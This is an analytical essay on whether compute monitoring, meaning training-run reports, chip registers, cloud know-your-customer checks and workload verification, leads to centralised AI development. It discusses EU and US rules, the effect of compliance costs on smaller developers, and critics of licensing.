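# Whether Compute Monitoring Implies Centralised AI Development

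## What compute monitoring and centralised development mean

Compute monitoring means collecting and checking information on who holds the chips that train large AI models, who uses them, and for how much training. Critics say it leads to a single AI project or a surveillance state, while defenders compare it to inspecting a factory. Under a proposal called Plan A, the United States and China would each know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could defect from a joint agreement. Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that several readers of the proposal called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The blurb for a podcast reading of his essay describes a milder possibility, in which a small number of powerful companies face inspections, paperwork, security standards and higher costs.

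The debate is heated partly because people conflate two fears, surveillance and centralised power. A commenter on *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, an essay on the same debate, quotes an AI policy specialist who saw no plausible way to manage the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) without global surveillance or globally centralised power. The specialist treats the two as alternatives, whereas the critics claim that surveillance leads to centralised power.

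### Compute and its four properties

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, the developer passes a large amount of data through the model on a set of chips and adjusts the parameters until they fit the data. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less compute per request than training but more in total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates from around 2020 that inference accounted for between 60 and 90 per cent of AI computing. A list of chip owners therefore does not show which of them train models.

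The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware, and the two are easy to confuse. They are connected by

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The 10^26 and 10^23 figures are compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty begins. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations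 in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

Data, algorithms and the people who work with them also matter to AI development, but one reason to monitor compute is how fast its use has grown. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. They also argue that compute has four properties that the other inputs lack.

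A large computing cluster is detectable because it draws a lot of power and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. For example, a 20,000-chip machine announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. But finding the building does not show what runs inside it. To establish that, the owner has to keep records and hand them over.

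Compute is excludable because people must own or rent an AI chip to use it, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. Two people also cannot use the same processing time at once. A published algorithm has neither feature, as the American government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable as well. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good measure of the talent in a research team. But the amount of compute measures the effort put into training, and only loosely what the resulting system can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the longer report, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level. Training it took fewer than 10^23 operations,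 about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and very few firms design them or build the machines that print their circuits. A government that wants to know where chips go can therefore start with a handful of companies.

Detectability and quantifiability let an authority gather information, while excludability lets it, or the chip's owner, keep someone from computing. The concentrated supply chain makes both easier. This seems to be the best basis for the critics' worry, since chips that are easy to count are also easy to withhold.

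### Watching, allocating and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues sort the policy uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. They give example mechanisms for each, but say they disagree a good deal among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

Visibility is the ability to track and assess who develops and uses advanced AI. The mechanisms are estimates from public information, compulsory reports by cloud providers and developers, an international register of AI chips, and methods for checking what a data centre is computing without exposing private data. Know-your-customer checks, which require chip sellers and cloud providers to establish who their customers are, also provide visibility. An authority with all of these mechanisms would know a great deal about AI development but would have no say in whether a given training run goes ahead.

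Allocation is the ability to influence who builds which systems, and when. It can spread development out. For example, governments can pay to give particular groups access to computing through hardware, cloud vouchers or public supercomputers, which the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "public compute". Allocation can also concentrate development, and one of the mechanisms Sastry and colleagues describe is a joint AI "megaproject". The megaproject is the item on their list closest to a single project, and it is in a different category from the chip register.

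Enforcement is the ability to make developers comply with rules. Proposals include chips that can connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, which would cap cluster size, and hardware that an authority could restrict remotely. A more speculative proposal would cryptographically split the "start switch" for a risky training run among several parties, so that none could start it alone.

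Only visibility is monitoring in the sense used here. The categories overlap slightly, because Heim and colleagues also list monitoring of activity as a means of enforcement, alongside limits on access. That is reasonable, since no one can punish a breach without learning of it. But while enforcement needs information, a government can gather information for statistics, export policy or early warning without ever acquiring the power to stop anything. Whether governments that start by gathering information tend to go on to enforcement is a political question that the classification cannot settle.

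### Four outcomes called centralisation

"Centralisation" is the less precise of the two terms in the dispute. It can refer to at least four outcomes, and people who agree about one may disagree about another. In the table, "frontier training" means training AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day, and a "frontier developer" is an organisation that does it.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example without the other three |
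|---|---|---|
| Centralised development | One organisation or joint project carries out all frontier training | A treaty merges all frontier developers into one project, which keeps its scattered data centres and answers to no single authority |
| Market concentration | A few independent developers hold most of the activity, though no one has ordered it | Four rival companies outspend everyone else, each at many sites of its own, and need nobody's permission |
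| Physical consolidation | Chips stand in fewer sites, whoever owns or uses them | Forty developers of similar size rent chips on the same five campuses from competing landlords |
| Central control | One authority can refuse, stop or allocate training, whoever carries it out | A licensing office rules on every large run by forty developers of similar size, each with its own sites |

The treaty example is the least stable of these. For a project to remain the only one, someone would probably have to keep newcomers out, and whoever did so would hold central control. The example of the four rivals is closest to the present situation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes a concern that a small number of corporations and countries control most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data that frontier development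 needs. Sastry and colleagues had already found that three American companies dominated the cloud market outside China, and that most major model developers were either owned by one of them or in partnership with one. This concentration developed without any government register of AI chips.

Three further terms describe different kinds of dispersal rather than points on one scale. In distributed training, one organisation trains a single model across several of its data centres, so the chips are spread out but the organisation still controls development. In decentralised training, many independent contributors train a model together over the internet, so the development itself is shared. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This spreads the model's use, and often its further adaptation, but a single company may have done all the original training.

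In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a rough research note published by Forethought (2024), Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" more narrowly than is usual, to mean merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. A commenter objected that this definition is too narrow. If the government regulates heavily enough to hold back a race between companies, the commenter wrote, then a central process is "deciding who can train what models when with what methods", and one might as well call that centralisation.

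Tom Davidson replied that the two authors had used "centralised" to mean that just one project does the pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of a training run. Rules that enforce good safety practice or set conditions on new training runs do not count as centralisation in this sense. He said this definition ties the word to the concern about concentrated power, because he thinks one project with sole control of an enormously powerful technology is importantly different from several regulated projects.

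This definition of centralised development works well because it gives a clear answer in awkward cases. If one project pre-trains the only frontier model and fifty companies adapt it and sell access, for example, development is centralised. The definition is also regional, since "Western" here more or less means American and a rival Chinese project is allowed for. But it leaves out central control. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that several projects might need a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. The commenter would call that arrangement centralised, but Davidson would not. They are describing the same institution, and much of their disagreement disappears once each outcome has its own name. A real worry remains, because a body that can refuse any training run can also refuse every run but one. The number of projects would then depend on the body's restraint,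 or on the law that binds it.

### What "implies" can mean

Written out as an argument, the disputed inference looks something like this:

1. To monitor compute, a government must impose duties on developers, know where the chips are, and learn of each large training run.
2. The duties drive out smaller developers, chips are easier to keep track of in a few places, and an authority that learns of each run comes to decide whether it may go ahead.
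3. With fewer developers, fewer sites and a power to refuse, all frontier training ends up in one organisation.
4. Therefore compute monitoring implies centralised development.

The second premise combines three claims, about market concentration, physical consolidation and central control, and each corresponds to a different row of the table. Any of them could be true while the others are false. The third premise has to connect these outcomes to a single developer, but critics seldom argue for it. If someone shows that reporting duties hurt small companies and concludes that monitoring implies a single project, they have changed the meaning of "centralised" partway through the argument.

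The word "implies" is also ambiguous. On the strictest reading, monitoring logically entails centralised development, so monitoring without centralised development is impossible. One coherent counterexample refutes that claim, even if it is unlikely or undesirable. The forty licensed developers in the table can therefore serve as a counterexample whether or not they would be good policy.

A critic more often means that monitoring tends to cause centralisation. If M stands for monitoring and C for centralised development, the claim is that

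P(C | M) > P(C | not M), with the other causes of C held fixed.

The last clause is the difficult part. When the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, the cost of keeping up reduces the number of frontier developers even without a reporting law. A fall in that number after such a law would therefore prove little unless someone could say how far it would have fallen anyway. The size of the effect matters too, because a law would satisfy the inequality whether it raised the chance of a single project from 5 per cent to 6 per cent or to 60 per cent.

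The weakest reading is that monitoring makes centralisation easier. A government that had decided to close every developer but one would save time if it already had a list of chips and their owners. This can be true even if no government ever makes that decision, so the absence of a single centralised project is not evidence against it. The government would still need other things, including legal authority and a way to switch machines off. Because so few companies make and sell advanced chips, a determined government without a monitoring system could probably compile much of the list from their sales records.

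## What monitoring records and what it leaves to developers

Compute monitoring takes four main forms. Developers report their large training runs, a register records who holds AI chips and where, cloud providers check who their customers are, and inspectors or devices verify what a data centre is running. Reports need no new technology, which may be why lawmakers started with them. But a government with only reports must trust developers to report accurately, and most proposals for the other forms are meant to fix that.

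### Reports above a compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the presumption remains in the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The same article requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. A handful of companies made such models when the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the threshold, and the Commission noted that this might change.

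A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the notification contains the estimated compute and the method of calculation. Its description does not list the model's parameters, code or training data as required.

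Suppose a company plans a model of 400 billion parameters and will train it on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut text. A common approximation gives the compute in advance:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For the planned model this gives

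6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. The European Commission (2025) gives training compute its own annex in its guidelines on the Act. The law firm BCLP describes two ways of making the estimate there, from the model's architecture, as above, or from a log of how much the chips worked.

Once the company has fixed both numbers, it knows that the model will cross the European threshold, so the two-week notice period starts before training does. If the run lasts 90 days at a steady speed, the notice is due well before day 25, when total compute passes 10^25 operations.

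The company then has two sets of duties. According to the European Commission, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider of one of the most advanced models must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that the evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A provider from outside Europe must also appoint a representative there.

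The company still decides whether to train the model, when to start, what design and data to use (within copyright law), how many chips to buy, where to put them and what to charge. It notifies the Commission but does not need a permit to begin. With the notice, it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission still designates the model as posing systemic risk, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new evidence.

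A developer could also plan a training run to stay below the threshold. With the same 400 billion parameters, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 4.2 trillion tokens, so a run on 4 trillion would avoid the presumption. The Commission could still classify the model based on its capabilities.

Slaughter and May, another law firm, explains that a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A small company that tunes the model to read medical records would probably stay far below it.

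The European duty to notify depends on where the developer plans to offer its model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes earlier research and prototyping. Yet the European Commission wants providers to notify it as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. These positions are consistent if the company intends to offer the model in Europe. A company that trains such a model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe seems to have no duty to notify the Commission.

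The American order of 2023 would not have covered the example, which falls below its threshold of 10^26 operations. Above that threshold, developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training run, the security of the model's parameters and the results of adversarial tests. The order also required reports on computing clusters, including their location, if they exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

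Under the order's two thresholds, a developer could have done a reportable run on a cluster that nobody had to report. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) assume that a run of 10^26 FLOP lasts 90 days and that the chips achieve 34 per cent of their peak. On those assumptions, such a run needs a cluster with a peak of 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, and the example needs about 1.4 × 10^19, both below the threshold for reporting a cluster. Heim and colleagues say that the order would have missed some clusters able to train frontier models. Neither threshold has applied since January 2025, when Executive Order 14148 revoked the order, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

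American states have tried to narrow the duty to larger companies. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because compute gets cheaper every year, that threshold alone would eventually have covered smaller developers, so the legislature added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act combine a compute test with a company revenue test, so two companies that train identical models may have different duties.

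### Registers of chips and their locations

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. With a chip register, a government could at least check whether a company owned the hardware for a run.

In the version Ansari describes, each advanced chip has a unique identifier, and the register tracks it from manufacture to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Manufacturers would presumably report production and sales, and owners would report transfers and sites. The authority would learn the number, type and address of a company's chips, but not which models the company was training, on what data or for which customers.

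The register does show an upper limit on how much training an owner could do. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. At that rate, an owner of 20,000 chips could reach about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in the same time. The owner decides whether to train a model with the chips or run one for users, and the register does not record that choice. The owner also chooses the site, although a move would require a new entry.

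An authority that distrusts the stated address could measure the chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner who delays the reply can make the chip seem farther away but never nearer, and measurements from several servers narrow the area down. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Registers and software-based location checks are both rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

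The main user of location data would be a government enforcing export controls on chips. The same measurement could also support what Ansari calls region locking, in which a chip disables itself if nobody can verify its location. Ansari counts location tracking as monitoring and region locking as enforcement. This distinction is right, because an authority can track chips without region locking them. The two are technically close, though, and a critic can reasonably ask who could add the disabling mechanism later.

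### Identity checks by cloud providers

A register lists owners, but many developers rent computing power. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that compute providers, the companies that supply it, act as intermediaries between developers and the government. In their scheme, a provider could secure its data centres, keep records, verify customers' claims and, in some cases, enforce rules by cutting a customer off. Know-your-customer checks would be part of the record-keeping and verification.

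When a customer asks for enough hardware to train a frontier model, the provider verifies the customer's identity. It already holds names, payment details and the internet addresses people log in from. For a large or suspicious customer, it might also trace the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately controls the company, as banks do. It then multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the hours of rental and a typical rate of use. This gives the customer's compute budget, the most compute it could have used on any single run. Providers already keep most of this data for billing.

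The law determines which records reach the government. Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases providers should keep the records until an authority has legal grounds to ask for them, but that a large training run could require an immediate report. Customers keep their code, data and training settings, which providers generally cannot look at.

A customer who wants to avoid the report can split a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues propose watching the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer with enough chips to cross the threshold in a normal training period stands out early. But this works only if providers report in the same way and somebody combines the reports. Ansari notes that a customer can also move to a provider in another jurisdiction.

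The scheme treats a company that owns its data centres as, in effect, its own customer, so the company could not avoid monitoring by calling a training run internal use. This matters for centralisation because the largest developers have close ties to the cloud companies. Without the rule, a startup that rents chips would face checks that its cloud provider's own AI laboratory avoided.

The American order required providers to report when a foreign person used their services for a run above 10^26 operations, while American developers reported their own runs. To carry this out, the Department of Commerce proposed rules that would have made providers verify all foreign customers, whatever their size. Critics objected on grounds of privacy and competitiveness. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to domestic customers but confine them to frontier-scale use. They expect little effect on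 competition, since these customers run workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but they say the question needs a broader analysis than they give it. They also suggest that combined, anonymous figures on who uses compute could help a government notice unequal access and act against monopoly.

The developer can still choose its provider, model and schedule, but it can no longer rent computing power at this scale anonymously. Whether it can still choose to train at all depends on what the provider may do with its findings. Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider that withholds computing power until the customer shows that it has notified the government of a large run. The customer can meet that condition by sending the notice. In another of their examples, the provider waits until the customer has obtained the relevant approval. The provider's procedure would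 be much the same in both cases, but only the second lets an authority block the run by refusing approval. The 2023 order allowed the government to have foreign customers cut off for repeated malicious cyber activity, but gave it no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model.

### Checking what a data centre runs

An upper limit on compute does not show how a customer used it, but large training runs do leave traces. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who trained software on such data to tell AI workloads apart, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. They doubt that the result would carry over to commercial clouds, where hardware and software vary more, and they think that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too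 high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. If the error rate were the same for all workloads, 1,000 innocent ones would produce about 50 false alarms, and errors would be more common if developers disguised their runs.

Providers currently cannot answer more detailed questions, such as whether a developer used a certain dataset or ran a certain safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually make this possible. It uses a sealed area of the chip to prove a particular fact about a computation to an outsider while keeping everything else secret. Ansari reports that versions for current AI chips do not yet cover work spread over many chips, so they cannot verify facts about frontier training.

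Rival states that want to check on each other have a harder task, because neither can rely on the other's cloud companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task in two. Each side declares its large uses of compute, and verifiers confirm that the declarations are true and look for undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent approaches to this verification.

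One approach would use security features inside the chips to log traces of their activity. Two more use separate devices. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors record physical quantities such as power use, which verifiers can compare with the levels expected from the declared work. The remaining three rely on people. Staff can report violations through protected whistleblower programmes, verifiers can interview staff, and intelligence agencies can use their existing methods. These three are the closest to ready, although their value depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal they are. The hardware still needs a great deal of research, and some of it does not exist.

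Under this scheme, the declarations disclose what a state or company ran. Ideally, equipment that both sides trust would analyse the intercepted data and output only a verdict, so that models, data and code remain confidential. Baker and colleagues limit the scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it does not cover university laboratories or most companies.

The rule that verifiers are checking determines what a developer may still decide. In Baker and colleagues' example, a developer may train whatever it likes, but it must test a frontier model for its potential to help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. The same taps and sensors could check a limit on the size of training runs, or an agreement that only one joint project may train models.

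Some hardware classed as monitoring or verification can also restrict what a chip does. Ansari's taxonomy lists twenty mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Under monitoring, it includes on-chip meters with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and others that halt the chip at a fixed total. Under verification, it includes a licence that slows or stops the chip when it expires, and the split "start switch" for training runs. By the definitions used here, all of these are means of central control. Meters can also record operations without limiting them, as counters in H100 chips already do. A law that called for "monitoring hardware" could allow either kind, so the technical specification matters as much as the name. There is some time to settle it, since Ansari cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years to develop such mechanisms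 fully and another four years to get them into enough data centres, whereas inspectors could visit sites now.

Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could "centralize information and power". They propose limiting verification to large-scale compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An agency that could see into every developer's training runs would hold a collection of secrets that no company has, even if forty companies remained free to train. This risk is a reason to restrict what verifiers see and pass on.

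### Compute as a measure, and spending as an alternative

All these duties assume that compute is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve attention. Pistillo and colleagues defend it as one of the best filters available. A developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards, and frontier training costs so much that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. They also say that compute does not track every risk, and they want any threshold to trigger further scrutiny and to have a procedure for updating it.

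Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Developers can also improve a model without another large training run, by giving it longer to work on each answer or by training it on the outputs of a larger model. A fixed compute threshold may therefore miss a capable small model. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold also covers more models that are well behind the frontier, so the law can apply to more developers without being changed.

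In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider these problems serious enough to look for a different trigger. They give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. They also ask what counts as training. Developers use models to generate artificial training data, restart failed runs and try techniques that turn out to be useless, and a law must specify whether to include each of these. If the company in the example had used a further 7 × 10^25 FLOP to generate artificial text, its model would be above or below 10^26 depending on whether that compute was counted.

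Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the test could instead count only spending on compute. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a high enough threshold would spare startups and so reduce the pressure towards market concentration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

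The two triggers cover different companies. A developer that spends $300 million a year and trains the example model would come under the European presumption but not the spending rule. One that spends $2 billion on many small models could come under only the spending rule. Under that rule, a company might regularly report what dangerous capabilities it has found in any of its models and what precautions it has taken, and nobody would need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

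Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is the clearest case of a law for monitoring particular companies. They want regulators to be able to consider how a company guards its algorithms, vets its staff and uses its models internally, none of which appears in a report on training compute. A covered company could therefore keep less information private than under a compute threshold, while a company below the trigger would have no duties under the law. The choice of trigger doesn't settle how strict the law should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention duties ranging from disclosure to something like the licensing and constant inspection of nuclear power plants. They think some meaningful transparency requirements are justified, but take no position on the stricter options.

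Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few companies at the frontier this would be obvious. The second is harder to answer. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, and say that strict rules on possessing such models would endanger personal liberty. If these abilities did spread, pressure to monitor smaller developers would grow, and the exemption that now protects them might be removed.

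### Whether any of these duties entails fewer developers

The table shows what each duty records and what it leaves to developers when applied on its own, without a licence, a list of banned customers or a cap on training.

| Duty | Does it limit how many develop? | Does it limit who they are? | Does it limit where they train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report above a compute threshold | No | No, though the EU requires a representative from foreign providers | No |
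| Chip register | No | Owners must identify themselves | No, though moves need a new entry |
| Know-your-customer check | No | Customers must identify themselves | No |
| Verification of workloads | Only if the rule being checked does | Only if the rule being checked does | Only at sites that verifiers can check |
| Disclosure above a spending level | No | No | No |

The first column has no limits in it because the duties are conditional. A reporting law has the form

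for every developer x: if x trains above the threshold, then x reports.

Forty developers can all satisfy this, and so can one. Adding the other duties does not change the result, since each of the forty can also register its chips, identify itself to its cloud provider and admit inspectors. A law that logically required centralised development would need a different form, such as

at most one x trains above the threshold.

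That sentence does not follow from any number of conditional duties. A licence requirement falls between the two. It has the form "if x trains above the threshold, then x has permission". Forty developers can also satisfy it, but only if the authority gives all of them permission.

A conditional duty can still exclude developers who are unable to fulfil it. If a law demanded cryptographic proof of everything a frontier training cluster had computed, no developer could comply, because confidential computing does not yet work across many chips. The law would amount to a ban on frontier training. More realistic duties are ones that some companies can fulfil and others cannot afford to. Those could reduce the number of developers without setting a limit, but whether they do is an empirical question about money and staff.

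## Whether the cost of compliance drives out smaller developers

### How concentrated compute already is

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

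The best figures by country are a little older. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines that came into operation between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China 15 per cent. The share owned by companies rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. The dataset includes only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, although Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

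Ownership of chips is a poor guide to who develops models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Still, on these estimates OpenAI used less than three times as much as SpaceXAI. If the world total is near 20 million, as Google's quarter share implies, the five developers together used about 30 per cent of it. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs products such as the systems that choose advertisements. By the definitions used here, the market is concentrated,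 but development is far from centralised.

The cost of training and the supply of chips and power are the main causes driving out smaller developers. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at an American government laboratory, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. They find that the hardware cost of the leading machines has roughly doubled every year. Smaller developers also have to compete with very large buyers for chips. Epoch AI notes in its methodology that Nvidia's top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Colossus needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. If current trends continue, the leading machine in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses.

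None of these causes depends on a reporting law, and the companies' share began to climb more than four years before the American order of 2023. Monitoring and concentration would also tend to appear together even if monitoring had no effect, because governments find it easier to monitor an industry with few firms. For example, if governments monitored four of five concentrated industries and one of five dispersed ones, 80 per cent of the monitored industries would be concentrated, against 20 per cent of the unmonitored ones, even if monitoring had not changed the number of firms in any industry.

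To isolate the effect of compliance costs, a researcher would have to compare similar developers on either side of a threshold, or follow two similar markets while the law changed in only one. Either would be hard at present because compute thresholds are new and cover few developers. The case that compliance drives out smaller developers therefore depends on a general argument about fixed costs and on evidence from other industries.

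### How a fixed cost falls on large and small developers

Suppose that a law costs every developer it covers $5 million a year, for lawyers, engineers who run the required tests, an outside evaluator and secure records. If the cost does not vary with size,

share of training budget = annual compliance cost ÷ annual training budget.

Now suppose that the legislature exempts developers with training budgets below $50 million. The table shows the burden with and without the exemption.

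| Annual training budget | Burden with no exemption | Burden with an exemption below $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $49 million | 10.2% | 0% |
| $50 million | 10% | 10% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| $2 billion | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Without the exemption, the smallest developer would probably have to stop training models or find a buyer, while the cost to the largest would be negligible. The exemption completely solves this problem for the smallest developer but does nothing for the developer with $100 million, whose burden relative to its size is still twenty times that of the developer with $2 billion. It also makes the cost of compliance jump at $50 million.

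The step in compliance costs affects growing developers. A company with $54 million could spend just under $50 million on training and owe nothing. If it set aside $5 million for compliance, it would have $49 million left for training. It would need more than $55 million before crossing the threshold let it spend more on training. With $60 million, it could spend $55 million on training, only about $5 million more than it could with $50 million. Some developers would stay just below the threshold for this reason. Banks seem to do something similar. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, reviews research in which banks near a regulatory threshold grew more slowly than banks well below or well above it.

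A legislature can reduce the jump in compliance costs at a threshold by adding duties in stages, as the EU does to some extent with its two sets of duties. It can also set duties whose cost grows with the developer's size, such as a test for each model released. The total cost is then a fixed amount plus a percentage of the developer's budget, and only the fixed amount puts small developers at a disadvantage.

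In the model, a fixed compliance cost weighs least on the developers that are furthest ahead. It could remove a developer with $60 million and discourage one with $100 million, but it gives five companies that each spend billions no reason to leave. Reducing those five to one would take something else, such as a merger, a failure in the market or a government order. Compliance cost could therefore increase market concentration, especially by reducing the number of mid-sized developers, without leading to a single project.

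### The critics' case

The critics' best-known texts are mostly about licensing, and their arguments go beyond the cost of compliance. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard 2023) responds to a white paper on "frontier AI regulation" and to the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, both of which proposed standards for developing models and ways to enforce them. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thinks these measures would severely concentrate power.

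Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as a manufacturer couldn't guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If the law demands such a guarantee, the developer can only keep the model to itself and offer a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. People inside the company can still study the full model, adapt it and use it to build the next one, so outsiders fall further behind. Howard thinks requiring a licence makes this worse, because a newcomer needs permission before it may build anything as good as the incumbents' models. He adds that the industry could capture the licensing board.

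Howard also describes pressures towards concentration that don't come from regulation. Google has more data than anyone else, gains more whenever people use its products, and makes its own chips. He therefore claims that regulation adds to an existing tendency, but doesn't say how much. He is less hostile to duties to disclose information than to licences. He would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he approves of the AI Act's disclosure rules. A duty to report the FLOP used in training wouldn't require developers to guarantee safety, so most of his argument doesn't apply to it.

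Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that requiring a licence to build state-of-the-art models would limit their development to a handful of companies, which may make several risks worse. Thousands of applications would share one model's security flaws, for example, and a job applicant rejected once by the model might be rejected everywhere. Those few companies would also have great influence over which opinions people encounter when they talk to chatbots.

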